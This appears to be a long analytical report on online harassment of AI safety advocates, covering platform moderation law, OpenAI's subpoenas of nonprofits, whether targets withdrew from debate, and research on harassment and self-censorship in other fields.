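The DSA requires X to let people report illegal content, decide on their reports, and assess and reduce "systemic risks" from its service, including risks to public debate and mental well-being. It does not require X to stop pile-ons as such. According to eucrim, the systemic-risk duties concern a platform's design and large-scale effects more than individual posts. A regulator could ask X whether its ranking encourages mass abuse, but could not use those duties to have one meme about Brandt removed.

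Results also vary by country. In the period covered by its DSA report, X received about 33,900 notices of illegal or harmful speech from Germany and deleted or blocked content in about 18,100 cases. For France, it did so in about 5,700 of 25,000 cases. X usually blocked the post only in the country concerned, so an American account's illegal insult against a German researcher could remain visible in the United States.

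A 2024 EU directive on violence against women deals with crowds more directly. It requires member states to make it a crime to join others in publicly threatening or insulting a person online when this is likely to cause serious psychological harm. Governments have until June 2027 to put it into national law. France has had a related offence since 2018, which can cover someone who sends a single message knowing it is part of a repeated attack. Laws like this solve the problem of the 770 people who each wrote to Brandt once, but someone could be prosecuted for a joke because strangers made the same joke.

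Britain's Online Safety Act has required platforms since March 2025 to assess the risk of illegal content and to remove it quickly once they know about it. This covers criminal threats and harassment but not lawful mockery. In November 2025 the regulator, Ofcom, published voluntary guidance on protecting women and girls, which suggested preventing pile-ons by limiting how fast people can post.

### No reported enforcement in the e/acc episodes

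Press coverage of the OpenAI crisis, the SB 1047 fight and Coxon's resignation does not mention X suspending an e/acc account, removing a post or making a statement about the abuse. Musk's remark about a "psy op" came closest to a public response, but he made it as one of Coxon's critics. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that X did nothing, because reporters seldom check whether a post later disappeared and X does not announce most of its decisions.

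The posts that journalists quoted most likely broke no rule, so X could have enforced its rules strictly and still taken no action against them.

Targets may also have received worse messages that they did not report to X. X's European figures suggest that it would be very unlikely to notice such messages without a report.

X might also enforce its rules weakly when people threaten AI researchers. *X's Enforcement Gaps on Dehumanization and Threats of Violence Against Muslims* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2026) tested how X handled anti-Muslim posts and found that X applied its policies inconsistently. Scott Wiener's complaints to other platforms in 2020 also had little effect. But neither case shows that anyone reported an e/acc threat to X and got no help.

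The target of a pile-on could establish how the platform responded by publishing their reports and the replies they received, with dates. Researchers could learn more about e/acc from fifty such records than from X's 69 million complaints.

### Mockery and mass targeting

The case for leaving harsh mockery up is strong here because the argument is about power. AI safety figures ask governments to restrict a major technology, and some have sat on the board of a company that builds it. People who would live with the results should be able to laugh at these figures. A ban on "too much" criticism would protect Marc Andreessen and Sam Altman as well as Helen Toner, and would probably protect the two men more often, since more people criticise them.

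Moderators also make many mistakes. According to the European Commission, EU users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own procedures, and companies reversed 30 per cent of them, or about 50 million. The error rate for all decisions must be lower, since people presumably appeal the decisions they think are wrong. On X, a broad power to judge mockery would also belong to a participant in the dispute, because Musk owns an AI company and has attacked AI safety advocates himself.

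The case for limiting mass targeting holds even if each joke is tolerable on its own. Eight hundred replies can bury the one that makes a serious objection, and can make it impossible for Brandt to use her account for days. X warns in its own policy that harassment can "jeopardize" people's ability to express themselves. Brandt has a right to free speech too, and a crowd can interfere with it even if nobody in the crowd meant to.

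These two arguments conflict much less if platforms control delivery and leave the posts alone. People can be free to mock Brandt to their own followers without having a right to send her 800 notifications. Slower replies during a surge, better filters and Bluesky's detachable quotes would all reduce the burden on her without deleting anyone's posts. But Andreessen could also use detachable quotes to separate his posts from other people's corrections, which would make it harder for readers to see what he had said. Critics could still describe or screenshot the original post, whereas they would have nothing to show if it had been deleted.

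## Whether AI safety advocates withdrew from public debate

Some AI safety advocates and effective altruists have publicly explained why they avoid X, held back from public debate for a while, or stopped mentioning their affiliations. A few cited hostility, but most gave other reasons, and none said that abuse from e/acc accounts made them stop speaking. Several of the best-known targets have kept speaking publicly, some more often than before.

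### Avoiding X

The most direct complaint about hostility comes from JWS, a pseudonymous member of the Effective Altruism Forum, in *JWS's Shortform*. At the end of 2024, JWS wrote that X was "not a nice place to be an Effective Altruist", that attacks came from all directions and that pushing back was no fun. JWS did not say who the attackers were. The post also says that JWS identified with effective altruism less than they had in a long time, but X may not be the reason. After a conference in London that year, JWS had complained that a San Francisco Bay Area faction devoted to AI safety controlled much of the movement's money and power.

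JWS made the remark about X while praising Matt Reardon, who had stayed there to argue. The post also praised the alignment researcher Jacques Thibodeau for holding friendly discussions with people hostile to AI safety. The post is therefore evidence that X had become unpleasant for effective altruists and that some of them put up with it.

Other people avoid X because they believe it harms their thinking. In online discussions among people who follow AI safety, some advise alignment researchers to stay off the site because it rewards short, reactive posts and constant approval-seeking. One person who had blocked it for more than half of the previous two years found on return visits that even people worth reading were caught up in poor arguments. Another worried that the quarrel with e/acc was becoming a culture war that would cloud the AI safety community's judgment. Critics of this advice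 replied that researchers could write elsewhere and use X only to post links.

Fear of abuse and dislike of poor argument are hard to separate in practice as reasons for withdrawing. Someone who leaves a feed full of "decel" jokes could honestly give either reason, because the jokes are unpleasant and settle nothing. People may also prefer to cite a website's low standards because that is more dignified than saying its users frighten them.

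Helen Toner described a third kind of reluctance in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025). She had just become interim head of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and was discussing whether its analysts should build personal followings online. Some were keen, but others, especially those who had worked in intelligence, felt more like "Oh God, shoot me before you make me go on Twitter". Former intelligence officers have reasons to dislike publicity that have nothing to do with e/acc. Toner also said most of her team did not share the AI safety community's expectations about AGI, so few of them would count as AI safety figures.

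Refusals to talk to reporters are even harder to interpret, because people seldom explain them. When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote about AI safety influencers that April, the funder Coefficient Giving declined to comment and Jaan Tallinn did not respond. But Coefficient Giving had given Fortune a long statement defending its work five months earlier, so it had probably not withdrawn from public debate.

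### Dropping the effective altruist label

In these accounts, people most commonly withdrew by no longer calling themselves effective altruists, a change that began too early for e/acc to be the main cause. People who had been happy to use the label began calling themselves "EA adjacent" after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, a year before the OpenAI crisis. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's biggest donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

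Alix Pham, who organised events for EA Switzerland, wrote in *On owning our EA affiliation* (2024) that several people, most often in the policy world, had declined to speak at Pham's events or even share an announcement, for public relations reasons. One said they would gladly have taken part if the event had had a different name. Pham had also missed out on a job, partly because of working for an EA organisation.

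These harms are real, but they came from cautious speakers and an employer, not from a crowd on X. Mockery on X could have made those people more cautious, though Pham does not say so. A commenter under the post thought the movement's reputation on Twitter was "pretty bad" and guessed that about 90 per cent of news articles mentioning it were negative. In 2024, people could fear for their reputations because of FTX, the OpenAI crisis and newspaper coverage, as well as mockery from accounts such as Beff Jezos.

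Pham also asked an AI governance organisation whether the OpenAI crisis had damaged it. The organisation had always been open about its founders' links to effective altruism, and Pham expected its contacts to trust it less. Its leaders said that people outside the movement had instead come to them for help understanding what had happened. This is one organisation's account of its own reputation, but it directly concerns the episode in which e/acc accounts were most active.

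Many people avoided the "effective altruist" label for reasons other than fear. A development economist commented on Pham's post that strangers in the Bay Area would hear "EA" and wrongly assume that the economist considered AI risk very important. Another commenter found it arrogant to call oneself an effective altruist. A commenter on *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma* thought that people dropped the name mainly to avoid seeming biased. A different commenter wanted distance from racism and far-right sympathies within the movement. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now say only that they work on AI safety, because they want broader political alliances than a niche philosophy allows.

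One of Pham's commenters did mention attacks, arguing that any group name gives opponents something to damage and that good ideas spread better without a name. That is a tactical judgment about how to protect the ideas, and someone who had never received a hostile message could reach it too.

A company that sells software to businesses and governments might well prefer not to be known for a controversial philosophy such as effective altruism. In March 2025, Wired quoted Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, as saying that effective altruism was "a bit of an outdated term" and that she did not identify with it. Amanda Askell, an early employee, said that she had met effective altruists at the company but that the movement was "not a theme of the organization". Neither woman cited fear as a reason for her position. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the Effective Altruism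 Forum, objects that Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded one of the movement's most prominent funders and had joined Anthropic that January.

Hiding ties to effective altruism can also make the hostility worse. The charge that effective altruists had infiltrated OpenAI gave people a reason to keep quiet about their ties, but when someone discovers those ties later, the secrecy looks like evidence of infiltration.

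### Sacks, Kwon and the subpoenas

In October 2025, two powerful men publicly questioned the motives of AI safety advocates within about a week of each other. One was David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. After Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay saying that AI developers were growing powerful systems they did not fully understand, Sacks accused him of concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that Anthropic was scaring people to get rules that favoured it.

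In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought that Clark was sincere and that the disagreement was philosophical. Even Liron Shapira, who considers Anthropic one of the worst offenders for building AI at all, agreed that its employees were genuinely worried. A company can benefit from rules that its founders sincerely want, so sincerity does not answer the whole complaint. But Sacks had alleged a hidden strategy, and that claim needed evidence of deception.

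The other man was Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. That August, OpenAI had also subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of Encode, for documents. A sheriff's deputy served the subpoena at Calvin's home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, and Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Encode had also co-sponsored SB 53, Scott Wiener's successor to SB 1047, which the legislature was then debating.

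Calvin gave his full account on October 10 in a thread on X. Goldman (2025) reports in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* that Calvin believed OpenAI had used the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Kwon replied that it was legitimate to ask whether a competitor was behind Encode, because it had sided with Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding. Calvin said Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it.

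Kwon published the subpoena's nine requests, and *OpenAI #15*, a newsletter post openly hostile to the company, reproduces them. Several fit his explanation, such as the requests for any donations from Musk and any messages exchanged with him. The seventh does not, because it covers "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", with Musk's involvement as only one example. Another covers everything about OpenAI's governance. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who often disagrees with safety advocates, thought the text contradicted Kwon's account of it.

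Kwon answered that lawyers routinely begin by asking for "all" documents and then negotiate. That may explain the breadth of the request, but a lawyer interested only in Musk could have limited it to documents about Musk and SB 53. Kwon also explained the use of a deputy. He said the law firm had used its standard delivery service, deputies often do such work part-time, and someone had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange it.

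Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, also received a demand like Calvin's at his door in Oklahoma, as did his organisation. Kwon said the group had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to OpenAI's restructuring plan. Johnston said neither he nor his group had any part in the lawsuit. The San Francisco Foundation's *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), quoting NBC News, reports that at least seven non-profits received subpoenas, including the foundation itself, which had criticised OpenAI over what the company owed to charity. All the recipients had criticised OpenAI, but not all of them worked on AI safety. OpenAI's lawyer, Ann O'Leary, said the company wanted to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

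The recipients were frightened. Calvin called it the "most stressful period of my professional life" and said that opposing such a valuable company was "terrifying" for an organisation with three full-time employees. Sunny Gandhi, his colleague at Encode, also said it was terrifying to have a company of that size come after them. That month, TechCrunch ran Zeff's article about Sacks and Kwon under a headline saying that Silicon Valley "spooks" AI safety advocates. They were afraid of a company with lawyers, and this is much better evidence of fear than anything AI safety advocates have said about e/acc accounts.

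The subpoena episode is weaker evidence that advocates went silent. Calvin held back most of the story for about two months, but he told Goldman that he wanted people to discuss the merits of SB 53 rather than a fight between Encode and OpenAI. He had talked to the San Francisco Standard about the subpoena in September. Encode refused to hand over any documents. Tyler Johnston wrote that the tactic had not worked on him, but that it might have if he had been "just a bit more green, or a bit more easily intimidated".

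Calvin, Gandhi, Johnston and the San Francisco Foundation's Judith Bell all complained under their own names. Others had good reason to want anonymity. Johnston said that complying would in effect have given OpenAI a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. A former OpenAI employee who read that might decide not to call him, or might ask a reporter not to name them. Anonymous supporters had also helped Astral Codex Ten with its account of SB 1047. Sources who ask for anonymity are wary of someone, but that could be an employer or a court.

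### Advocates who kept speaking

Toner was a likely candidate to be silenced by hostility, given the attacks on her after the OpenAI crisis, but she continued to speak publicly. She discussed China and AI regulation on a podcast in March 2024 and gave a talk at the TED conference that spring. After her interview with The Wall Street Journal in December 2023, she gave no account of the crisis of comparable length until a podcast in May 2024. The investigation into Altman's dismissal may explain the gap, since people often say little during an investigation. *Former OpenAI board member explains why* (2024) reports that when she shared the May podcast, she called it her first long interview since the investigation had closed.

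CSET's list of Toner's public work has more than thirty entries from the start of 2025 to August 2026, compared with about twenty from the four and a half years before the crisis. She testified to a House subcommittee in May 2025. In April 2026 she told the Senate Judiciary Committee how Chinese firms were copying the abilities of American models, according to CSET (2026). The list is a rough measure, because her employer chose what to include and it mixes interviews with research reports. The increase may also reflect that Toner had become head of CSET and that AI had become much bigger news. The list shows that the attacks did not drive her from public life, but she might have said more, or said it differently, without them.

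Supporters of regulation also tried again in California, where the legislature passed SB 53 with votes from both parties in September 2025 and Newsom signed it at the end of the month. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Clark Barrett and several founders of technology companies in favour of the bill. It includes only people who were willing to be quoted, so it cannot show how many others declined.

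The new bill was also much easier to support. It required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protected whistleblowers, but it created no new liability for harm caused by AI. Toner called the debate over SB 1047 "awful" and described SB 53 as less controversial. Its supporters may have asked for less because they had lost in 2024, because a panel of experts had recommended a narrower approach, or because they were tired of the abuse, and the bill's success is consistent with all three explanations.

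Encode returned as a sponsor, but the Center for AI Safety Action Fund did not. Dan Hendrycks, the director of its parent organisation, had received the most personal criticism in 2024. The group may have wanted to avoid a second round, the campaign may have thought that other sponsors would attract less opposition, or the group may have been busy with something else. Nobody has publicly explained its absence.

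AI company employees who supported SB 1047 took a greater risk than most of its academic supporters, because they were disagreeing with people who could fire them. In September 2024, at least 113 AI workers signed the public letter supporting the bill. Kwon has since pointed out that OpenAI told its staff they were free to support it. That is to the company's credit, though the need to say so suggests that some people had doubted it. The letter gives a minimum count of people willing to speak, but it doesn't show what share of those who agreed with it signed, and it leaves out the quiet supporters Daniel Eth mentioned.

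Calvin kept criticising OpenAI after the subpoena. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused the company of breaking California's AI safety law by releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said the safeguards in question did not apply because the model could not work independently for long enough, and Calvin attacked that explanation on X (Fortune, 2026). By autumn, with Jacob Coxon's resignation and the warnings from his former colleagues, AI safety advocates had a larger audience than ever.

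### People missing from the record

A handful of people have said publicly that abuse led them to stop posting about AI risk. The total number who stopped is hard to count and could be small or large, because others may have stopped without explaining why. If abuse had led 60 researchers to stop and one in twenty had explained why in public, there would be three statements. There would also be three if only six had stopped and half of them had explained.

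The people who kept speaking are also unusually well placed to do so. Toner has a secure university position and years of experience in Washington. Calvin is a lawyer with an organisation behind him and thousands of sympathetic readers. A 24-year-old researcher on a one-year contract has none of these advantages, and could see what happened to Toner or Calvin and decide to write about something else. Toner's many interviews don't show whether researchers like this have withdrawn.

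Even when someone has clearly gone quiet, many things besides a pile-on could explain it, most obviously worry about their employer. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, opened his criticism of the subpoenas by calling it "possibly a risk to my whole career". He published it anyway, but others with the same worry presumably did not. In October 2026, twenty House Democrats pressed Sam Altman about safety researchers OpenAI had fired and asked him to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

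Money can have the same effect. Coxon gave up his shares by leaving Anthropic when he did. An employee with a mortgage might wait for the shares to vest, or stay for years. Confidentiality agreements are harder to detect, because they may forbid signers to explain their silence. Someone who has signed one and also gets abusive replies will find it much easier to talk about the replies than about the agreement.

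Political power is a further and growing deterrent. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Sacks had left his White House post by April 2026 and started his own super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. An AI safety group that hopes to influence Congress has to consider what such a group might spend against its allies. That autumn, the Pentagon's posts against effective altruism gave anyone who depended on government work another reason to be careful. Memes from anonymous accounts are the smallest of these problems, though they may be the one these people see most often.

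### Comparing targets with similar people

Researchers could learn much more by comparing people who faced a pile-on with similar people who did not. They would count each person's posts about AI, media interviews, articles and public testimony before and after the episode. The invented figures below show what the result might look like.

| | Posts a month before | Posts a month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
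| Targets | 30 | 21 | −9 |
| Similar people nobody attacked | 30 | 24 | −6 |

Looking only at the targets, one would conclude that the pile-on cost them nine posts a month. But the other group also posted less, perhaps because the news had moved on or X had become less popular. The best estimate of the pile-on's effect is the difference between the two changes:

−9 − (−6) = −3

It is hard to find people similar enough to compare with the targets of pile-ons. People usually become targets just after doing something noticeable, such as firing a chief executive or testifying for a bill, when they are posting and giving interviews far more than usual. Their activity would soon fall even without a pile-on. The comparison group should therefore consist of people who also did something noticeable that month but did not face a pile-on. For SB 1047, researchers might compare supporters who received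 hundreds of hostile replies with equally senior supporters who testified at the same hearings and received few.

Researchers would also have to decide what counts as withdrawal. Toner now writes a newsletter, and someone who moves from X to a newsletter is still taking part in the debate. Another person might post as often as before but switch from regulation to uncontroversial technical results. A third might delete their account, which would remove their posts from the data unless someone had saved a copy. The researchers would need to read a sample of what people wrote, and look for them in other places, before concluding that anyone had gone silent.

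The number of cases is a serious obstacle. Suppose that the monthly change in a person's posting typically varies by about 15 posts for reasons unrelated to abuse. With ten people in each group, the uncertainty (standard error) in the difference between the groups would be

√(15²/10 + 15²/10) ≈ 6.7

An effect has to be about twice that size to stand out from chance, so the study could detect a loss of 13 posts a month but not a loss of three. Detecting a loss of three would require about 200 people in each group, and far fewer than 200 pile-ons against AI safety figures have been documented. Researchers could detect smaller losses by including targets who are not famous, whom nobody has yet tried to list, and by following each person for many months so that ordinary variation averages out.

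Even a large study of targets would miss the people who only watched. If one pile-on leads fifty junior researchers to keep their opinions to themselves, the target's own silence may be a very small part of what is lost. A study could follow close colleagues of a target and compare them with people in similar jobs elsewhere. Interviewers could also speak to both groups in confidence, including people who have left the field, and ask about other reasons for silence, such as employers, shares and lawyers, before mentioning abuse, to avoid leading them.

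## Surveys and experiments on harassment and silence in other fields

Researchers have studied harassment among academics, scientists, journalists and politicians far more than among AI safety figures. In surveys and interviews, some people in those professions say abuse led them to change their work or speak less in public. Experiments are better at isolating causes, but their results are mixed, and they usually test the effects of a few hostile messages about strangers, not weeks of abuse aimed at the participants.

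### What harassed researchers gave up

For *I'm a Professor, which isn't usually a dangerous job* (2021), Doerfler, Forte and colleagues interviewed 17 people in late 2020 about online harassment and its effects on their work. Most were academics, and a few were journalists or activists with close ties to universities.

Several researchers had changed what they studied. One had received hateful messages over a study of the forum 4chan and decided to avoid such sensitive projects, although that paper became one of their most cited. A tenured woman had stopped writing about how people treat women online because she expected another backlash. Others had put off controversial research until they had tenure, and a professor of queer art had seen excellent doctoral students quit because they did not feel up to the fight.

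This kind of withdrawal is hard to see from outside. The 4chan researcher and the tenured woman both kept working, so a count of their papers or posts might show no change.

Universities made a large difference, for better or worse. Two people moved to another institution because their own would not support them enough to continue. One professor who feared a libel suit could not get even general advice from the university's lawyers. Three reported discrimination or harassment by administrators or heads of department, and one said a museum had censored a work after a politician threatened its budget.

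Nine of the 17 researchers had seen accusations that their research was part of a conspiracy. Critics of one computer scientist posted a screenshot of a web page listing defence grants, as proof that the scientist was a government shill. AI safety researchers funded by effective altruists face much the same accusation.

The interviews can't show how often harassment leads to silence, because Doerfler and colleagues looked for people who had been harassed, starting with their own contacts. The researchers may also have missed some of the worst outcomes, since people who have left academia are harder to find.

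### Scientists who spoke about COVID-19

In 2021 Nature surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken to the media or posted on social media about COVID-19. Times Higher Education reported that more than a quarter of them "always" or "usually" got personal attacks or comments from trolls after speaking about the disease. Business Insider lists the figures for specific experiences.

| Reported experience | Scientists | Share |
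|---|---|---|
| Attacks on credibility | 189 | 59% |
| Emotional or psychological distress | 134 | 42% |
| Threats of physical or sexual violence | 72 | 22% |
| Death threats | 47 | 15% |
| Physical attacks | 6 | 2% |

According to the European Science-Media Hub's *Scientists under fire* (2022), scientists said that a high volume of negative reactions affected their willingness to talk to the media again. However, Pia Lamberty, a social psychologist who studies conspiracy theories, continued her public work despite repeated threats. She kept private details offline and would not post pictures that revealed her location.

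These percentages probably overstate how common abuse was among scientists in general. IFLScience's *COVID-19 Pandemic Unleashed Death Threats, Violence, and Abuse on Scientists* explains that the questionnaire began with an Australian survey and went out through science media centres in several countries. These centres put scientists in touch with reporters, so they mostly know people who appear in the news. Scientists who had received abuse also had more reason to answer. If, for example, 2,000 scientists got the questionnaire and everyone who had received a death threat replied, the true share would be about 2 per cent rather than 15.

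*The dark side of public visibility*, a survey of 732 academics who write for the news site The Conversation Canada, recorded less abuse. Just over a quarter had received toxic comments, which led some to censor themselves and communicate less with the public about research. The comments were most often ideological (70 per cent) or sceptical of expertise (47 per cent), and 22 per cent were sexist. The two surveys asked different questions, so their results are only roughly comparable. The Canadian academics are probably more like AI safety researchers, whose critics also mostly attack their ideology and expertise.

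### Sex and seniority

Sexist abuse does not necessarily make women in politics more likely to quit. Jarman's working paper *Toll of Trolls* compared more than three million tweets that tagged American state legislators between 2015 and 2018 with the later career decisions of 1,247 legislators. Men and women received similar amounts of general hostility, but women received nearly twice as much hostility that referred to their sex. Even so, women were less likely than men to leave office in relation to hostility, and more often ran for a different office.

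Jarman suggests that women who could not tolerate such abuse may never have run. If so, a study of people who are already prominent will miss those whom hostility put off earlier.

Jarman's measure counts calls for a legislator's resignation as hostile, although many such calls are ordinary politics. Jarman also collected the tweets in August 2022, by which time Twitter or the users who posted them could have deleted some of the worst. Legislators also leave office for many reasons unrelated to Twitter.

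In *The Silenced Text*, Yan and Bernhard isolated the effect of a woman's name more cleanly. In two field experiments, they randomly changed the names of campaign volunteers who texted supporters to ask them to join a protest or call their representatives. Volunteers with female names got more replies that were offensive or told them to be quiet, but supporters were also more likely to agree to their requests. The experiments did not measure whether the volunteers gave up.

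Seniority brings more abuse but also more protection from it. For *Gendered Online Abuse Against Women in Public Life*, Watson (2025) interviewed 50 women in academia, journalism, policing and politics. A former British MP said that she read the abuse herself as a junior minister, but that after she became a leader her staff spent hours going through it for her. The abuse then hurt her staff rather than the person speaking publicly.

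One of the women, an American academic, would not discuss trans rights at all, saying the likely reaction "genuinely scares me". Another, a Scottish politician, did not want to stand for office again, partly because of the abuse she had received during a campaign. Watson did not interview men, so the book cannot show whether they would have reacted differently.

### Experiments on people who witness abuse

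A pile-on might also silence people who only watch it. Reich and Bachl tested this with 750 German internet users in June 2020 in *Do Sexist Comments Hinder Participation in Online Political Discussions?* Everyone saw an online discussion beneath an article on parental leave that quoted a female scientist. Some saw a version that included a comment questioning her ability because she was a woman, and two replies that joined in.

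Women who read the sexist comments were more afraid of being attacked if they posted, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Men's fear increased by a similar amount, but neither group became less willing to comment. A researcher who says that pile-ons are frightening has therefore not necessarily stopped posting.

The experiment could easily have missed a real effect on posting. Average willingness to comment was only 2.2 on a scale that starts at 1, so it had little room to fall. Reich and Bachl also used fairly mild sexism, partly for ethical reasons, and asked participants what they would do instead of observing what they did.

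A Danish experiment with 2,000 people used much harsher material, including real threats that politicians had received on social media. Participants found these messages almost completely unacceptable, but were no less willing to take part in politics than people who had read nothing. Most of them were not politicians, though, and may not have imagined themselves as the next target. A junior AI safety researcher who sees a colleague under attack has more reason to imagine that.

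*The Causal Effects of Political Incivility in Social Media Discussions* describes an experiment that did find some withdrawal. Participants used a phone app with a feed of posts by artificial users that ran on GPT-4. Those with a ruder feed felt less comfortable sharing their views and were less likely to comment on political posts. But they wrote more posts of their own, and their writing contained more insults and profanity. Whether rudeness appeared to silence people therefore depended on whether researchers counted comments or new posts.

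Hostility can also hold people's attention. *Toxic content and user engagement on social media* (2025) reports an experiment in which a browser extension hid toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People who saw less of it spent less time on the sites, and their own posts became less toxic. This helps explain why pile-ons attract people. But most of the hidden content was presumably not about the participants, so the experiment provides little evidence about how hostility affects its targets.

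Most people say little in online political discussions, so a young AI researcher who never posts about regulation may just be like most people. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (2025) reports on 520 Americans who joined private Reddit communities to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks. The researchers tried social norms and incentives to draw out the quieter members, and concluded that such light measures were unlikely to close the gap between active and silent users.

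### Nina Jankowicz's resignation

Nina Jankowicz's case shows how hard it can be to tell whether harassment drove someone out. In April 2022 she announced on Twitter that she would lead the Disinformation Governance Board, a new body in the US Department of Homeland Security. She resigned within about three weeks.

Danielle Citron, a law professor, writes on the University of Virginia School of Law website that people published Jankowicz's contact details and sent messages threatening to rape and kill her. Security consultants advised Jankowicz and her husband to move house, but they couldn't because she was about to give birth to her first child.

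The Los Angeles Times article *As disinformation board's leader, she faced crush of online abuse* reports that the board also faced political opposition from Republican lawmakers worried about free speech and privacy, and that the department struggled to explain the board's purpose, funding and work. In May, Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas decided to pause the board, and Jankowicz resigned the next morning. She said that harassment would not silence her and was not the final reason she resigned.

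Her statement is good evidence that she did not quit simply out of fear. The abuse could still have contributed indirectly, because officials said Mayorkas paused the board partly over its negative reception, which included the abuse. He might have done so even without the threats, because of the legitimate criticism and the poor launch, and Jankowicz might have stayed despite the threats if he had not paused the board. Citron puts much of the blame on the government for shutting the board down instead of defending it.

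The same newspaper report includes clearer evidence from other women. Kiah Morris, a Vermont legislator, said she was quitting because of racist threats, and the British member of parliament Heidi Allen said that "vile" online hatred had exhausted her. The evidence is weaker for Amy Acton, Ohio's health director, who resigned weeks after protesters came to her house, because it rests only on timing.

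Jankowicz has continued to speak publicly, although the campaign against her may have helped to end her government job. She now runs a non-profit that works against disinformation. In *Online Abuse and US Politics* (Bailey, Jankowicz and Sobieraj), a conversation recorded in May 2025, she said that the abuse was still going on and that she sometimes wished she could withdraw.

### What helps targets

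Support from an employer has the best evidence, though nobody has tested it in an experiment. Doerfler and colleagues found that people with supportive institutions were more optimistic and kept working on contentious subjects. One tenured woman said she could stay as public as she was because she knew she would not lose her job. But people with tenure may get more support and also have less to fear, so their job security could explain some of the difference. Jankowicz wants employers to write a policy before anyone attacks their staff. Several women in the interviews had to help write one while still dealing with the harassment.

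Many of the 17 said the most effective response was to ignore hostile comments, leave them unread or block the people who wrote them. But threats can go unnoticed if nobody else is watching for them. One of Watson's interviewees, a member of parliament, learned from the police about a worrying tweet she had not seen. A colleague can read the messages so that the target doesn't have to, and watch for real threats.

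Reporting abuse often disappointed people. One professor told Doerfler and colleagues that complaining to Twitter "just made me sadder", because people boasted when the company rejected her complaints. A member of parliament told Watson that after she reported rape threats, the police gave her hundreds of pages of abuse to read as evidence. Reading it made her feel ill, and she gave up.

Responding publicly had very different results for two professors. A law professor said the harassment became far worse when she discussed it publicly. The queer art professor set up a website, gave talks around the country and gathered support from newspapers and cultural institutions, and felt that this succeeded. A public campaign may work better against an identifiable censor who could lose office than against a crowd of strangers.

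Other people can also speak up. One woman who had received rape threats was still furious with senior colleagues who privately agreed with her but had said nothing in public. Messages to the audience may also help. In a randomised trial, messages encouraging better behaviour cut reposts of hateful posts by more than half for the accounts whose audiences saw the messages most. The trial did not measure whether the targets of hate felt able to speak.

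Leaving a platform reduces abuse but also removes the target from the discussion. Some of the researchers had left social media for a while and found that it helped, but they recognised this as self-censorship. Leaving is easier for a famous professor than for someone who still needs to become known. One journalist told Watson that her book contract required her to tweet about the book.

### How far the findings apply to AI safety

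The results about threats apply least well. Most of the documented attacks on AI safety figures consisted of ridicule, labels and accusations about motives, which are unpleasant but do not make people fear for their children. The lack of reported death threats should not reassure anyone too much, though. Even if Helen Toner, Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Coxon had each faced the 15 per cent risk in Nature's survey, the chance that none of them received one would be

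0.85³ ≈ 0.61

Three people are simply too few to reveal a risk of that size.

Jankowicz's experience is more relevant to mockery. Her critics found a video of her singing about disinformation in a parody of a Mary Poppins song, and they still call her "Mary Poppins" and "the singing censor". She argues that each joke may look trivial to an outsider, but that thousands of them are a burden. An AI safety researcher who becomes a meme could feel the same way. However, Jankowicz also received death threats, so her case cannot show the effect of the jokes alone.

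Well-known AI safety figures are more like tenured professors and senior politicians than like the people who left their jobs. The studies suggest that these well-known figures will mostly keep speaking, as Toner has. Coxon had left his employer, but former colleagues publicly backed him within a day, support that the woman who received rape threats never got.

An employer that relies on outside funding can also be a source of pressure. The museum censored a work after a politician threatened its budget, and an AI safety group that depends on government contracts could react the same way to the Pentagon's posts against effective altruism.

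Junior researchers are the group to worry about most. They resemble the academics who waited for tenure before taking on a controversial subject, but AI companies and most think tanks don't offer tenure, so some could wait indefinitely. Nobody has surveyed them about this. Nature's questions would be a good starting point if researchers sent them to everyone who works on AI safety, not only to those who have already appeared in the news.
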